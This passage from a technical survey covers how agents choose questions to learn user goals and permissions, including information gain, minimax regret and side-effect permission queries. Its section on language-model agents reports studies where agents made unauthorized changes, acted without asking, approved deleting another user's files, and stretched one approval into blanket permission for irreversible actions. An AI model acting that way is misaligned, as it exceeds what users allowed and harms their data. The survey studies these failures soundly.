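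In their version, the options are trajectories of equal length from the same starting state. For each policy in q*, the agent picks a candidate goal that this policy serves better than the others in the set do. It then works out the best policy for that goal and follows it for a few steps. It doesn't use the policies in q* themselves, because each is a compromise between several goals and may look unlike anything a user would want. The agent estimates the conditional entropy for every possible starting state and should choose the state where it is lowest. (The paper says "maximizing", which appears to be a slip.)

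Zhang and colleagues compared query projection with three other ways of choosing the starting state: looking for the answer that would change the belief most, looking for trajectories that are far apart, and choosing at random. They ran 40 trials for each setting of the rock problem, with the rocks in new random places.

| Candidate goals (n) | Options (k) | Result for query projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
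| 5 or 10 | 2 | Higher EVOI than the other methods, with a larger lead when some rocks were worth more |
| 5 | 4 | Smaller lead |
| 10 | 8 | Smaller lead, and well below the policy question |

With eight options for ten goals, the choice of options matters less. It is also hard to find eight short trajectories from one state that reveal as much as eight policies.

The driving experiment had five candidate goals: avoid other cars, avoid them while preferring the left lane, avoid them while preferring the right lane, hit them, or change lanes just before a collision. With two options, query projection did as well as the policy question. The method that looks for trajectories that are far apart produced a choice between the left and right lanes, which doesn't reveal whether the driver wants to hit anyone. The method based on changes in belief was also worse with two options, but it caught up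 when there were more.

The advantage also fades if the agent can ask several questions. Query projection still did best with a few questions, but as the number approaches log₂ n, ruling out half the candidates each time becomes a good strategy. The belief-change method comes close to doing that. Projection also takes a few seconds longer than the simpler methods. All these experiments used simulated users who never made mistakes, and the agent knew exactly how they chose. The experiments show that the agent picked valuable questions, but they didn't test whether people could answer them.

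### Comparing robot trajectories

Robotics researchers usually start with a continuous range of goals instead of a list. They describe a trajectory by a few features, such as its speed and its distance from obstacles, and assume the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights that the robot has to learn.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had a program generate pairs of trajectories that a car could physically drive and ask a person which one they preferred. Each answer makes some of the possible reward weights less probable, so the total probability falls if the program doesn't rescale it. The program chose the pair it expected to reduce this total the most, a method called volume removal. In simulated driving, it found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate their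 own trajectories.

But *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) demonstrates a flaw in volume removal. If the two trajectories are identical, the response model gives each answer a probability of ½ whatever the weights are. Either answer halves the probability of every set of weights, which removes half the volume, yet the robot learns nothing because rescaling the probabilities restores its original belief.

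With two options, the volume removal score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the answers. It therefore depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split, and not on the reason for its uncertainty:

| Question | Volume removal | Information gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two identical trajectories | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Clear choice, each answer equally likely | 0.50 | 1 bit |
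| Clear choice, answers 70% and 30% likely | 0.42 | 0.88 bits |

Under volume removal, the question with identical options ties for the highest possible score, ahead of a useful question that splits the candidates unevenly. Nearly identical options have the same problem. For example, a robot learning how fast someone wants it to move, where any speed from 0 to 10 m/s is possible, might ask them to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s. Volume removal had worked in practice because the optimization software often got stuck on lower-scoring questions.

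Information gain avoids the problem because it subtracts the user's uncertainty about the answer. It takes no more computation than volume removal. Biyik and colleagues compared the two methods in four simulated environments, with 100 random sets of true weights. Information gain learned the weights faster in all four and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Adding an "about equal" option helped volume removal, since identical trajectories no longer scored best, but information gain still did better.

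The researchers then tested both methods on people, 15 with simulated driving and throwing tasks and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method a question came from. Participants rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behavior that the robot learned from those questions. The researchers had participants rank the features by importance before answering, to make their answers more consistent. People who hadn't thought about the features beforehand might do worse with either method.

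### Choosing between reward functions

The options can also be reward functions. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) builds on inverse reward design, an earlier method that treats the reward function a designer writes as evidence about the true goal. The method assumes only that this function produces good behavior in the training environment, where the designer tried it.

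In one example, a designer named Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. In the training environment, a $7 nonstop flight is best. Alice adjusts the weights on price and stops until the program picks it, and never notices that she forgot about overnight flights. Inverse reward design can't recover the missing preference because it learns only that the $7 flight is best.

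The active version offers Alice two reward functions that ignore stops. Optimizing the first gives a $6 overnight flight, and optimizing the second gives an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants, but she chooses the second, which shows that she dislikes flying overnight. Asking about inferior options lets the program learn how she ranks all the flights, not just which one she likes best.

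Alice can answer by looking at the behavior each reward function would produce. The agent can also ask a feature query, in which Alice sets the weight of one feature, perhaps with a slider, while the others stay fixed. Mindermann and colleagues argue that a feature query can cover hundreds of reward functions at once, while a choice between trajectories can't cover that many without overwhelming the user.

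They tested the method on choosing flights and on navigating a grid, with up to a million possible reward functions and 20 questions. A simulated user answered the questions, with an error rate that matched the agent's response model. After about five questions, small sets of reward functions gave better results in new situations than ordinary inverse reward design, even when the sets were chosen at random. Choosing the sets by information gain improved the results further. The method could also learn rewards that depended on combinations of features, although the questions used only simple weighted sums.

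The agent still can't learn a feature's weight from behavior in a training environment where that feature never appears. Mindermann and colleagues suggested having the agent design environments as well as questions.

### Judging behavior before it happens

A robot that learns about danger from its own experience may have to do something dangerous first. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) avoid this by showing the user imagined trajectories. Their method, ReQueST, trains a model of how the world behaves, then uses it to generate trajectories. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A group of neural networks learns to predict these labels, and the agent plans with the average of their predictions.

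The agent would ideally choose trajectories by EVOI, but this is too hard to compute here, partly because the agent may not know where it will eventually have to act. ReQueST instead generates four kinds of trajectory in turn:

- ones on which the networks disagree most;
- ones with the highest predicted reward, which can expose behavior that the networks wrongly consider good;
- ones with the lowest predicted reward, which provide more examples of danger;
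- ones that differ most from those the user has already labeled.

A further setting controls how realistic the trajectories have to be.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a target without entering a trap. It trained in the corner near the target and was then tested in the opposite corner, next to the trap. ReQueST learned to recognize all the unsafe positions, and its agent never entered the trap in the test. Methods limited to queries about trajectories the agent had actually followed did not learn to recognize any of these positions, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

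This was partly by design, since the other methods rarely came across the trap during training. ReQueST could also ask about any position, even one the agent couldn't have reached, and a simulated user labeled each position correctly. In a car racing game, where unrealistic images would be hard for a person to judge, realistic trajectories worked best. ReQueST still beat methods that asked about real driving or random imagined trajectories. The safety benefit applies only while the user answers questions, because the agent may still enter unsafe states while it gathers data for the world model.

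### Research in 2026

Recent papers still use comparisons between two trajectories, and most still use the Boltzmann model for the answers (called the Bradley–Terry model when there are two options). They change what the agent compares, what it can learn, or what it assumes about the user's attention.

*CRED* (2026) lets the robot choose the environment as well as the two trajectories. The same path might cross grass in one environment and gravel in another, so the robot can set up a comparison that reveals how much the user minds gravel. This way, the robot can learn about features that are missing from the training environment.

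*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) addresses rewards represented by a neural network. An agent that chooses its questions by information gain has to sample reward functions that are still plausible, which is hard because a network has so many parameters. The paper's method, PreferenceEKF, makes this sampling practical, so designers don't have to reduce the reward to a few weights first.

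*Asking Smarter Questions* drops the assumption that users take every feature into account. It replaces the single rationality coefficient β with a separate coefficient for each feature, and these can change from question to question. A low coefficient means that the feature has little influence on the answer. The robot predicts which features the user will pay attention to, sets the coefficients accordingly, and then asks about the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. If a user ignores how close the robot arm passes to a person, the robot no longer has to treat the answer as evidence that distance doesn't matter.

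*Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences* (2026) examines how far careful selection can reduce the number of comparisons needed. The study trained controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead, using either 280 comparisons or 20 selected ones. In tests from 200 starting points, results on one of the paper's two measures were similar, averaging 8.9 with 280 comparisons and 8.5 with 20 selected from an existing collection. When the program generated its own 20 pairs, the average was 9.6, but the controller's largest control inputs were about 40% smaller. These figures alone don't show how much the selection mattered, since 20 random comparisons might also have been enough.

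## Asking so as to limit the worst outcome

EVOI and information gain both require a prior belief about what the user wants, and an agent may have no good source for one. Chajewska and colleagues could estimate theirs from earlier patients' answers. A robot that is new to a household has no such records, and if it guesses the probabilities, poor guesses can lead it to ask poor questions. It can instead calculate how much the user could lose in the worst case, and ask the questions that reduce this loss.

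### Regret

The regret of a policy is the value the user loses because the agent didn't follow the best policy for their true goal. If x is the occupancy measure of the agent's policy and r is a reward function the user might have, the regret is

$$R(x, r) = \max_{y}\; r \cdot y - r \cdot x$$

Here r · x is short for the sum of r(s, a) × x(s, a), and y ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies. The agent doesn't know r, only that it belongs to a set 𝓡 of possible reward functions. Three further quantities follow:

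$$PMR(x, y) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}}\,(r \cdot y - r \cdot x)$$

$$MR(x) = \max_{y} PMR(x, y)$$

$$MMR = \min_{x} MR(x)$$

Pairwise maximum regret (PMR) is the most the user could lose by getting policy x instead of policy y. Maximum regret (MR) is the most they could lose by getting x instead of any other policy. Minimax regret (MMR) is the lowest maximum regret that any policy achieves. Regan and Boutilier describe this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the reward function that maximizes the loss.

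The program can compute maximum regret without assigning a probability to any goal. In the travel example, the nonrefundable ticket has a maximum regret of 32 (it scores −30 rather than 2 under goal 1), and the refundable ticket has a maximum regret of 8 (it scores 2 rather than 10 under the other goals). The program therefore buys the refundable ticket, which scores at most 8 points below the best choice whichever goal is true. If the traveler first rules out goal 1, the program can buy the nonrefundable ticket with no regret.

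The program could lower the figure a little by choosing at random. If it buys the nonrefundable ticket one time in five, the expected regret is 6.4 under every goal. The definition allows this because an occupancy measure can describe a randomized policy. However, a traveler who gets the wrong ticket may not accept this justification.

An older rule, maximin, picks the policy whose worst possible value is highest. It can give strange results when one of the goals makes every plan look bad. Suppose a plain ticket is worth 1 to everyone, and a ticket with a museum pass is worth 100 to people who like museums and 0 to people who don't:

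| Ticket | Dislikes museums | Likes museums | Worst value | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 99 |
| With museum pass | 0 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

Maximin picks the plain ticket to avoid losing a single point. Minimax regret picks the museum pass because it compares the tickets only under the same goal.

### Narrowing the bounds on rewards

Regan and Boutilier's 2009 method starts with an upper and a lower limit for each reward. In a bound query, the agent asks whether a reward is above or below the midpoint of its limits, so either answer halves the interval. If the user isn't sure, the agent can conclude that the reward is close to the midpoint. The agent then recomputes the policy with the lowest maximum regret, and stops when this regret is low enough.

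They tested two rules for choosing which reward to ask about. "Halve largest gap" picks the widest interval. The "current solution" rule also considers how much the reward matters to the policies in play. It picks the state and action with the highest score

$$\Delta(s,a)\,\max\{x(s,a),\; y(s,a)\}$$

where Δ is the width of the interval, x is the occupancy measure of the agent's current policy, and y is that of the adversary's. A reward that is uncertain by 50 points scores 0 if neither policy ever takes that action. A reward that is uncertain by only 10 points scores 30 if one of the policies takes the action three times in expectation.

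Regan and Boutilier combined each rule with minimax regret and with maximin, and tested all four versions on 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 5 actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The current solution rule with minimax regret did best. It reached a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50, though the agent couldn't yet prove how good that policy was. Except at the very start, it also beat the maximin versions at raising the worst possible value, which is what maximin optimizes.

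With minimax regret, halving the largest gap reduced the total width of the intervals to 15.6% of the original. The current solution rule left 67.8% of the width but removed the regret faster. It used no queries on most of the rewards and up to eight on a few of them.

A second test involved sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the combinations. The current solution rule with maximin asked about 68% of them.

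This is still a lot of questions. In the server problem, programs would answer them, and each answer would require a lengthy calculation. Few people would answer even 50 questions about numerical rewards, let alone 200. The simulated answers in these tests were also always correct. A wrong answer to a bound query puts the true reward outside its interval, so the guarantee on the loss no longer holds. Regan and Boutilier left mistaken answers to future work.

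Another drawback is that minimax regret bounds the loss once the answers are in, but gives no advance bound on the number of questions needed to reach a target, as *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) points out. The paper also notes that a bound for one set of options doesn't generally carry over to another. If the travel program gains access to a new airline, for example, it has to recalculate the regret and may need to ask more questions.

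### Why regret is hard to compute

If the agent has a finite list of n candidate reward functions, finding the policy with the lowest maximum regret is straightforward. It first computes V*ᵢ, the best achievable value under each candidate rᵢ, and then solves one linear program:

$$\min_{x,\,\delta}\; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \ge V^*_i - r_i \cdot x \;\text{ for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

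where x must also satisfy the flow constraint.

With intervals, there are infinitely many possible reward functions. The worst one for any policy is always at a corner, where every reward is at its upper or lower limit. But 50 rewards have 2⁵⁰ corners, or about a million billion, so the agent can't list them all. Regan and Boutilier instead build up the list as needed:

1. Find the best policy against the reward functions on the list so far.
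2. Find the reward function that gives this policy the most regret.
3. Stop if that regret is no higher than the list already implies. Otherwise add the reward function to the list and repeat.

The list usually stays short, but step 2 is slow. The adversary chooses a reward function and a policy together, which requires a mixed integer program with a binary variable for every action in every state. The general problem is NP-hard. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains NP-hard for a finite list of candidates if the transition probabilities can differ between them and the policy can't randomize.

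*Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) speeds up step 2. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one possible reward function. The adversary always uses a nondominated policy, because it chooses a reward function and compares the agent's policy with the best one for that reward. If the agent already has a list of all nondominated policies, it can replace the mixed integer program with one small linear program for each policy on the list. In the paper's tests on very small MDPs, this took about a tenth of the time.

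The agent can prepare the list before it meets the user. The list gets only slightly longer as the number of states grows, but much longer as the number of unknown rewards grows. These are averages over 20 MDPs with 64 states:

| Unknown reward parameters | Nondominated policies | Time to find them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

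A partial list of policies is often good enough. With 256 states and 6 parameters, the first 500 policies gave the minimax regret to within 2%, and each calculation took less than half a second.

The list can also change during the conversation. Each answer rules out some reward functions, so some policies on the list are no longer optimal for any that remain. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier replace these policies with new ones while the agent waits for the next answer. They also calculate how much value the missing policies could account for and add this to the computed regret so that the bound remains valid.

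They tested this on a model of a system that guides people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands. At each step the system can wait, give a prompt, give a more intrusive prompt, or call a caregiver. A caregiver would have to supply 12 reward values, such as how bad it is to interrupt someone. With an updated list, the bound on regret fell to 20% of its starting value after about 12 questions, and the system found the optimal policy after about 60. With a fixed list, it needed almost 35 questions to reach 20%, and then stopped improving at about 18%. A dozen yes-or-no questions is a reasonable number to ask a caregiver, but the answers were again simulated.

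### Asking permission for side effects

The worst outcome may also be so bad that no gain elsewhere would justify it. Zhang and colleagues address this in their 2018 work on side effects, dividing the features of the world into three groups. The agent knows it may change free features, such as its own location, and must not change locked ones. The rest are unknown, and the agent treats them as locked until the user says otherwise.

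To plan under this rule, the agent adds one constraint to the usual linear program. It sets x(s, a) to 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. The best policy that satisfies this constraint is called safely optimal.

In the example of the robot and the switch, the fastest route crosses the carpet. The next fastest requires moving box 1 and opening a door, and a slightly slower one requires moving box 2 and opening the same door. The slowest goes around all the boxes but still requires opening that door. The room also has a third box and another closed door. The robot doesn't know whether it may change the carpet, the boxes or the doors.

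It first works out which ones are worth asking about. A dominating policy is one that would be safely optimal for some set of answers, and a feature is relevant if some dominating policy changes it. The robot starts by pretending that nothing is locked and finds the best route. It then locks the features that this route changes, in different combinations, and plans again. Each new route may add features to the relevant ones:

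| Locked | Best remaining route | Other combinations this settles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Across the carpet | 7 |
| Carpet | Move box 1, open the door | 1 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Move box 2, open the door | 0 |
| Carpet and door | None | 3 |
| Carpet and both boxes | Around the boxes, open the door | 0 |

The four relevant features are the carpet, the door, box 1 and box 2. No route on the list touches the third box or the other door, so the robot never needs to ask about them. The last column shows how the robot saves work. The carpet route changes only the carpet, so it is also the best route for the seven other combinations that leave the carpet unlocked. In total, the robot can skip 11 of the 16 combinations. In the worst case, it would have to plan for all of them, and their number doubles with each relevant feature.

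The robot may be able to interrupt the user only once, with a question about at most k features. Zhang and colleagues choose these features by minimax regret, which means picking the question with the smallest worst-case regret. The regret of a question is the value the robot could lose by asking it instead of the best other question of the same size. To find the worst case, they imagine an adversary that picks a dominating policy changing at most k unknown features, and they assume the user would allow exactly those changes.

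Suppose the user has already allowed the robot to open the door, so it has a safe route of 20 steps. Crossing the carpet would take 10 steps, moving box 1 would take 12 and moving box 2 would take 13. If the robot can ask about one feature, the regrets are:

| Question | Worst case | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carpet | Only box 1 may be moved | 20 − 12 = 8 |
| Box 1 | Only the carpet may get dirty | 20 − 10 = 10 |
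| Box 2 | Only the carpet may get dirty | 20 − 10 = 10 |

The robot should therefore ask about the carpet. If it can ask about two features, it should choose the carpet and box 1, which leaves a regret of 7.

Their algorithm, MMRQ-k, finds the best question without checking every set of k features. It starts with any question, finds the adversary's policy against it, and adds to a pool the features that this policy changes. It then considers only questions about features in the pool, and stops when the pool no longer grows. If it starts with box 1 in the example above, the adversary uses the carpet, so the carpet joins the pool. When it tries the carpet, the adversary uses box 1, which is already in the pool, so the algorithm can stop without considering box 2. After finding the adversary's policy against one question, it also skips any other question that would do no more than that one to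 block the policy.

### When careful selection pays

Zhang and colleagues tested MMRQ-k over 1,500 trials on a 6 × 6 grid with 10 randomly placed carpets. The robot preferred to walk on carpets but didn't know which ones it was allowed to dirty. There was always a safe route along the edge, and the robot could ask one question before moving. They compared MMRQ-k with a brute-force search, random questions, and a greedy method called the chain of adversaries. The greedy method finds the adversary's policy, adds the features it changes to the question, and repeats until the question is full.

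MMRQ-k always found a question with the lowest possible regret, as brute force did, and was much faster for larger k. The chain of adversaries was often just as good when k was small, but did worse by comparison as k grew. When k was close to 10, even random questions did well, because almost any question covered the important carpets. The advantage of MMRQ-k was largest when the robot could ask about 4 of 10 relevant carpets, which gives 210 possible questions.

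*On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) reports that the chain of adversaries is faster than MMRQ-k, so it may be the sensible choice for short questions. MMRQ-k also did not scale in a later comparison, covered in the section on hidden subgoals.

The choice of question matters more if the user can attach conditions. For example, the user might forbid the robot to leave a door open but let it open the door and close it again. In a test with such options, the chain of adversaries selected two questions about the same door, because the answers could spare the robot the extra step of closing it. MMRQ-k selected one question about the door and one about the carpet, since closing the door takes only one step.

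Because a question chosen for the worst case could do badly on average, Zhang and colleagues also tested a user who allows each change with a fixed probability. MMRQ-k had lower expected regret than the greedy chain of adversaries, except when that probability was very low or very high. The choice of question makes little difference if the user rarely allows anything, and the greedy method does about as well as MMRQ-k if the user allows almost everything, because its optimism is then usually justified.

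### When no safe plan is known

MMRQ-k needs a safe plan to improve on, and sometimes the robot doesn't have one yet. In a 2020 follow-up, Zhang and colleagues look for the quickest way to find a safe plan or prove that none exists. The robot now asks about one feature at a time, and it needs a probability that the user will allow each change.

Suppose two routes lead to the switch, and both require opening the same door. One then crosses a carpet, and the other requires moving a box. The user allows the door with probability 0.5, and the carpet and the box with probability 0.6 each. Asking about the door first takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the user says no and the robot can give up at once. The natural approach of picking the route most likely to be safe and asking first about its most promising feature, here the carpet or the box, takes 2.24.

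Their method keeps track of progress toward both outcomes. To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot needs to find at least one locked feature on every route. To prove that one does exist, it needs at least one free feature in every blocking set, meaning a smallest set of features that would close off all the routes if they were locked. In the example, the blocking sets are the door by itself, and the carpet together with the box. The robot scores each question by the share of blocking sets it expects to clear plus the share of routes it expects to rule out:

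$$\text{door: } 0.5 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.5 \times \tfrac{2}{2} = 0.75 \qquad \text{carpet: } 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.5$$

The score can mislead when one outcome is much more likely than the other. If the door is allowed with probability 0.9 but the carpet and the box with probability 0.1, the robot still asks about the door first and needs 2.71 questions on average. A second version of the method estimates how many questions would remain after each answer. It asks about the carpet and then the box, and needs 2.09 questions on average.

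In 200 trials on a grid with up to 14 carpets, both versions asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy. Computing that strategy took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets, far longer than either version needed. The simpler rules that Zhang and colleagues tried were competitive only when the user was likely to allow most changes or unlikely to allow any.

This method uses probabilities, which minimax regret avoids, but only to choose questions. If the probabilities are wrong, the robot asks more questions than necessary, but it still won't change anything without permission.

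### Permission in language-model agents

Agents built on language models now face the same problem when they work with people's email, calendars and code. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies a similar rule to customer service, under the heading "Missing context is not permission." Before the agent changes anything, a separate program checks whether the agent has the information and approval for that action, and requests only what is missing. If a customer gives a reason for canceling an order, the program records the reason but doesn't treat it as approval. It then displays the exact action and its consequences, which the customer must confirm. Each confirmation allows the action once, and any change to the action requires a new confirmation. In Zhang and colleagues' work, by contrast, permission to change a feature covers every plan that changes it.

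Without such a check, language models often do more than the user allowed. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks, each with a list of the changes the user had authorized. In one task, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer's email but doesn't authorize it to comment on a linked internal ticket. The models made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. When the request was ambiguous, they acted without asking in 38.8% of runs, despite instructions to ask. These figures don't measure how much harm resulted.

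Coding agents commonly pause for the user's approval before acting, but some now get approval from a second language model instead. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) describes a case in which the agent tried to delete files belonging to another user, and the second model approved. When the original request stated that the agent could only touch the user's own files, the same model blocked the deletion. It had apparently treated the lack of a stated restriction as permission, which is the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' rule.

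An agent can also apply a user's permission more broadly than the user meant. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asked an agent to delete a file and, when the agent asked for confirmation, told it to go ahead without asking. The agent saved a note that this user prefers action over confirmation, "even for irreversible actions." A rule that limits each approval to one feature or one action would have prevented this, but the agent would have to ask again next time.

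### The price of caution

A common objection to worst-case reasoning is that it gives up too much in ordinary cases. Xu and Mannor make this criticism of robust planning for MDPs and propose computing the whole range of trade-offs between performance under the expected rewards and performance in the worst case. A designer could then see how much performance under the expected rewards they would lose for each improvement in the worst case.

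The objection is stronger against maximin than against minimax regret, as the museum example suggests. In Regan and Boutilier's 2009 tests, minimax regret policies also came much closer to the true optimum than maximin policies did. But minimax regret still does not account for how unlikely the worst case is, as the rent example showed. The result also depends heavily on the limits the designer sets, because wide limits let the adversary use reward functions that nobody has.

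Minimax regret can also change its ranking of two plans when a third becomes available:

| Plan | Value under goal 1 | Value under goal 2 | Maximum regret without C | Maximum regret with C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| C | 0 | 12 | – | 10 |

If the agent can only choose between A and B, it picks A. If C is also possible, it picks B. Its explanation would seem odd to a user, since nothing about A or B has changed. An agent that maximizes expected value never switches from A to B just because C was added.

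Much of what an agent loses by being cautious comes from having to commit to one plan before the user answers. Lutz and colleagues study an agent that prepares k policies in advance and picks the best one after it learns which candidate is true. In all their test problems, the largest fall in regret came from preparing a second policy, which often reduced regret almost to zero. An agent could get the same benefit by offering the two policies to a user who reliably picks the better one. In the travel example, offering both tickets reduces the maximum regret from 8 to 0.

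In the work on side effects, safety comes from treating unknown features as locked, and minimax regret is used only to decide which of them to ask about. Zhang and colleagues point out that even a crude method of choosing questions can't make the agent unsafe. A designer who finds minimax regret too pessimistic can therefore choose questions by probability and still treat unknown features as locked, as the 2020 method does.

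The locks may force the agent to take a slow route or do nothing. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) starts from the opposite assumption, that every action is safe until feedback shows otherwise. Its robot learns a penalty for each kind of damage. It uses information gain to decide where to ask and in what form, such as a request for approval or a correction, and accounts for the effort each form requires. In one test, every route to the destination caused some damage, so a robot that needed permission for each change could have been stuck. This robot looked for a less harmful route, which raised the average cost from 36 to 49.

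That robot can still do damage it hasn't learned about, and its simulated users always gave accurate feedback. The choice of default should therefore depend on what the agent could break. Learned penalties may be good enough when the agent might wear down grass, but not when it might delete files.

The guarantee that locks provide also requires that the agent can predict the effects of its actions, that the user answers correctly, and that the list of features includes everything the user might mind. For example, a robot with no feature for noise could get permission for every carpet, box and door it affects and still wake a sleeping child.

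## Finding goal conditions the user left out

The robot in Zhang and colleagues' work starts with no information about which features the user cares about. It could get some from the user's account of how the task should go. That account may be wrong, because people often misjudge what an agent can do, but Mechergui and Sreedharan designed their goal alignment algorithm to learn from such accounts.

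### Learning from a plan that won't work

In their main example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest tea leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard, and the shortest plan uses them. The user wants good leaves but hasn't included that in the goal. The user does tell the robot to fetch the ladder, put it next to the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea, but doesn't know that the robot can't climb ladders.

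The robot simulates the instructions in the user's model of the agent, meaning what the user believes about the robot's abilities and situation. Mechergui and Sreedharan write this model as an ordinary planning problem, with the actions the user thinks the robot can take and the state the user thinks it starts in. The robot can climb in this model, so the simulation gets past the third step, where the robot would have to give up if it treated the instructions as orders. The simulation ends in the state the user expects, in which there is tea made with water and good leaves, the robot has used the ladder, and the ladder is next to the cupboard.

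The robot can then look for its own way to bring about the parts of this state that matter. If its arm is long enough to reach the good leaves from the floor, for example, it can satisfy the user with a plan that looks nothing like the instructions. The method also works if users describe how they would do the task themselves. The robot then simulates the plan in a model of the user's abilities.

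In symbols, the stated goal S is misaligned with the true goal G* if some action sequence π, which really leads the robot to the state end(π), gives

$$S \subseteq \text{end}(\pi) \quad \text{but} \quad G^* \not\subseteq \text{end}(\pi)$$

Misalignment therefore depends on the agent and its surroundings as well as on the user's words. If a kitchen had only good tea leaves, a user asking for tea would not need to specify their quality.

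The user's plan limits what the true goal can be. If E is the end state the user expects, then

$$S \subseteq G^* \subseteq E$$

The true goal contains everything the user stated. It contains nothing outside E, because the user believes the plan achieves everything they want. Any subset of E that includes every stated condition is a candidate goal, so eight unstated conditions in E would give 2⁸, or 256, candidates.

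Asking "Is that all you want?" would probably not narrow down which conditions the user left out. The user didn't ask for good leaves because they pictured the robot climbing to the shelf where the good leaves are, and a general question doesn't change that picture. The robot therefore asks about one condition at a time, such as the quality of the leaves.

### The algorithm

The goal alignment algorithm asks as few of these questions as it can:

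1. Look for a plan that achieves the stated goal. If there isn't one, stop, because the true goal is out of reach too.
2. Look for a plan that achieves everything in E. If there is one, carry it out without asking anything.
3. Otherwise, score each unstated condition in E and start asking about the one with the highest score.
4. After a "yes", check whether any plan achieves the stated goal and all the conditions the user has confirmed. If not, stop and report that no plan exists.
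5. After a "no", drop the condition. If some plan now achieves the stated goal, the confirmed conditions and everything not yet asked about, carry it out. Otherwise, ask about the next condition.

The robot can stop asking questions early in three cases: the user confirms a condition that the robot can't achieve, the user confirms a set of conditions that it can't achieve together with the stated goal, or the robot finds a plan that covers every remaining candidate goal.

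In the tea example, the robot can't achieve everything in E because it can't use the ladder. If it asks whether the ladder matters and the user says no, it can achieve all the rest and doesn't need to ask anything else. It makes the tea with good leaves without asking about them. It also fetches the ladder and leaves it next to the cupboard, because having the ladder there is still on its list.

### Scoring the questions

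The score starts from the probability that each condition is part of the true goal. Mechergui and Sreedharan estimate this with an idea from Ramírez and Geffner's work on goal recognition. The user's plan is longer than it needs to be for a plain cup of tea, and a condition that explains the extra length is more likely to be something the user wants. The probability of condition f is proportional to

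$$e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi_U) - C(\pi_f)|}$$

Here C is the number of actions in a plan, π_U is the user's plan, and π_f is the shortest plan in the user's model that achieves both the stated goal and f. Mechergui and Sreedharan set the rationality coefficient β to 1.

Suppose that a user could expect plain tea after two actions (take the nearest leaves, make the tea). The instructions have five:

| Condition | Shortest plan that includes it | Difference from the user's plan | Weight |
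| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good leaves used | 5 actions | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder used | 5 actions | 0 | 1 |
| Ladder next to the cupboard | 4 actions | 1 | 0.37 |
| Water used | 2 actions | 3 | 0.05 |

The good leaves correctly score high, but so does the ladder, which was only a means of reaching them. Water scores lowest, even though people want it in their tea, because a condition that takes no extra effort can't explain why the plan is long. The formula can therefore detect only those goal conditions that took the user extra effort to satisfy.

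The algorithm next estimates how likely each question is to settle whether the robot can achieve the true goal. An exact calculation would have to test every possible set of conditions, so Mechergui and Sreedharan use an approximation. Let B be the conditions in E that the robot can't achieve together, and p_f the probability that the user wants f. The value of asking about f is

$$V(f) = p_f\,V_{\text{yes}}(f) + (1 - p_f)\,V_{\text{no}}(f)$$

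V_yes(f) is 1 if the robot can't achieve f, since a "yes" would then show that the true goal is impossible. Otherwise it is the product of the probabilities of all the conditions in B. V_no(f) is the same product with f left out. The product estimates the chance that the user wants everything in B, which would make the true goal impossible. It treats the conditions as independent, although in practice users who want one condition are often more likely to want certain others.

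In the tea example, B contains only the use of the ladder. The question about the ladder has a value of 1, however likely the ladder is to matter, because either answer removes the uncertainty. Every other question has a value equal to the probability that the ladder matters. The robot should therefore ask about the ladder first, and it needs only that one question.

Mechergui and Sreedharan report an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs of this example, with a maximum of 8. The formulas don't account for this many questions. The program may have used the weights directly as probabilities. The ladder would then have a probability of 1, as in the table, and every question would tie. If the program broke the tie at random among eight conditions, it would reach the ladder after 4.5 questions on average.

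The score also differs from EVOI in that it measures only whether an answer settles what is possible, not how good the resulting plan is. An agent using EVOI might ask one more question to avoid carrying the ladder across the kitchen.

### What the algorithm guarantees

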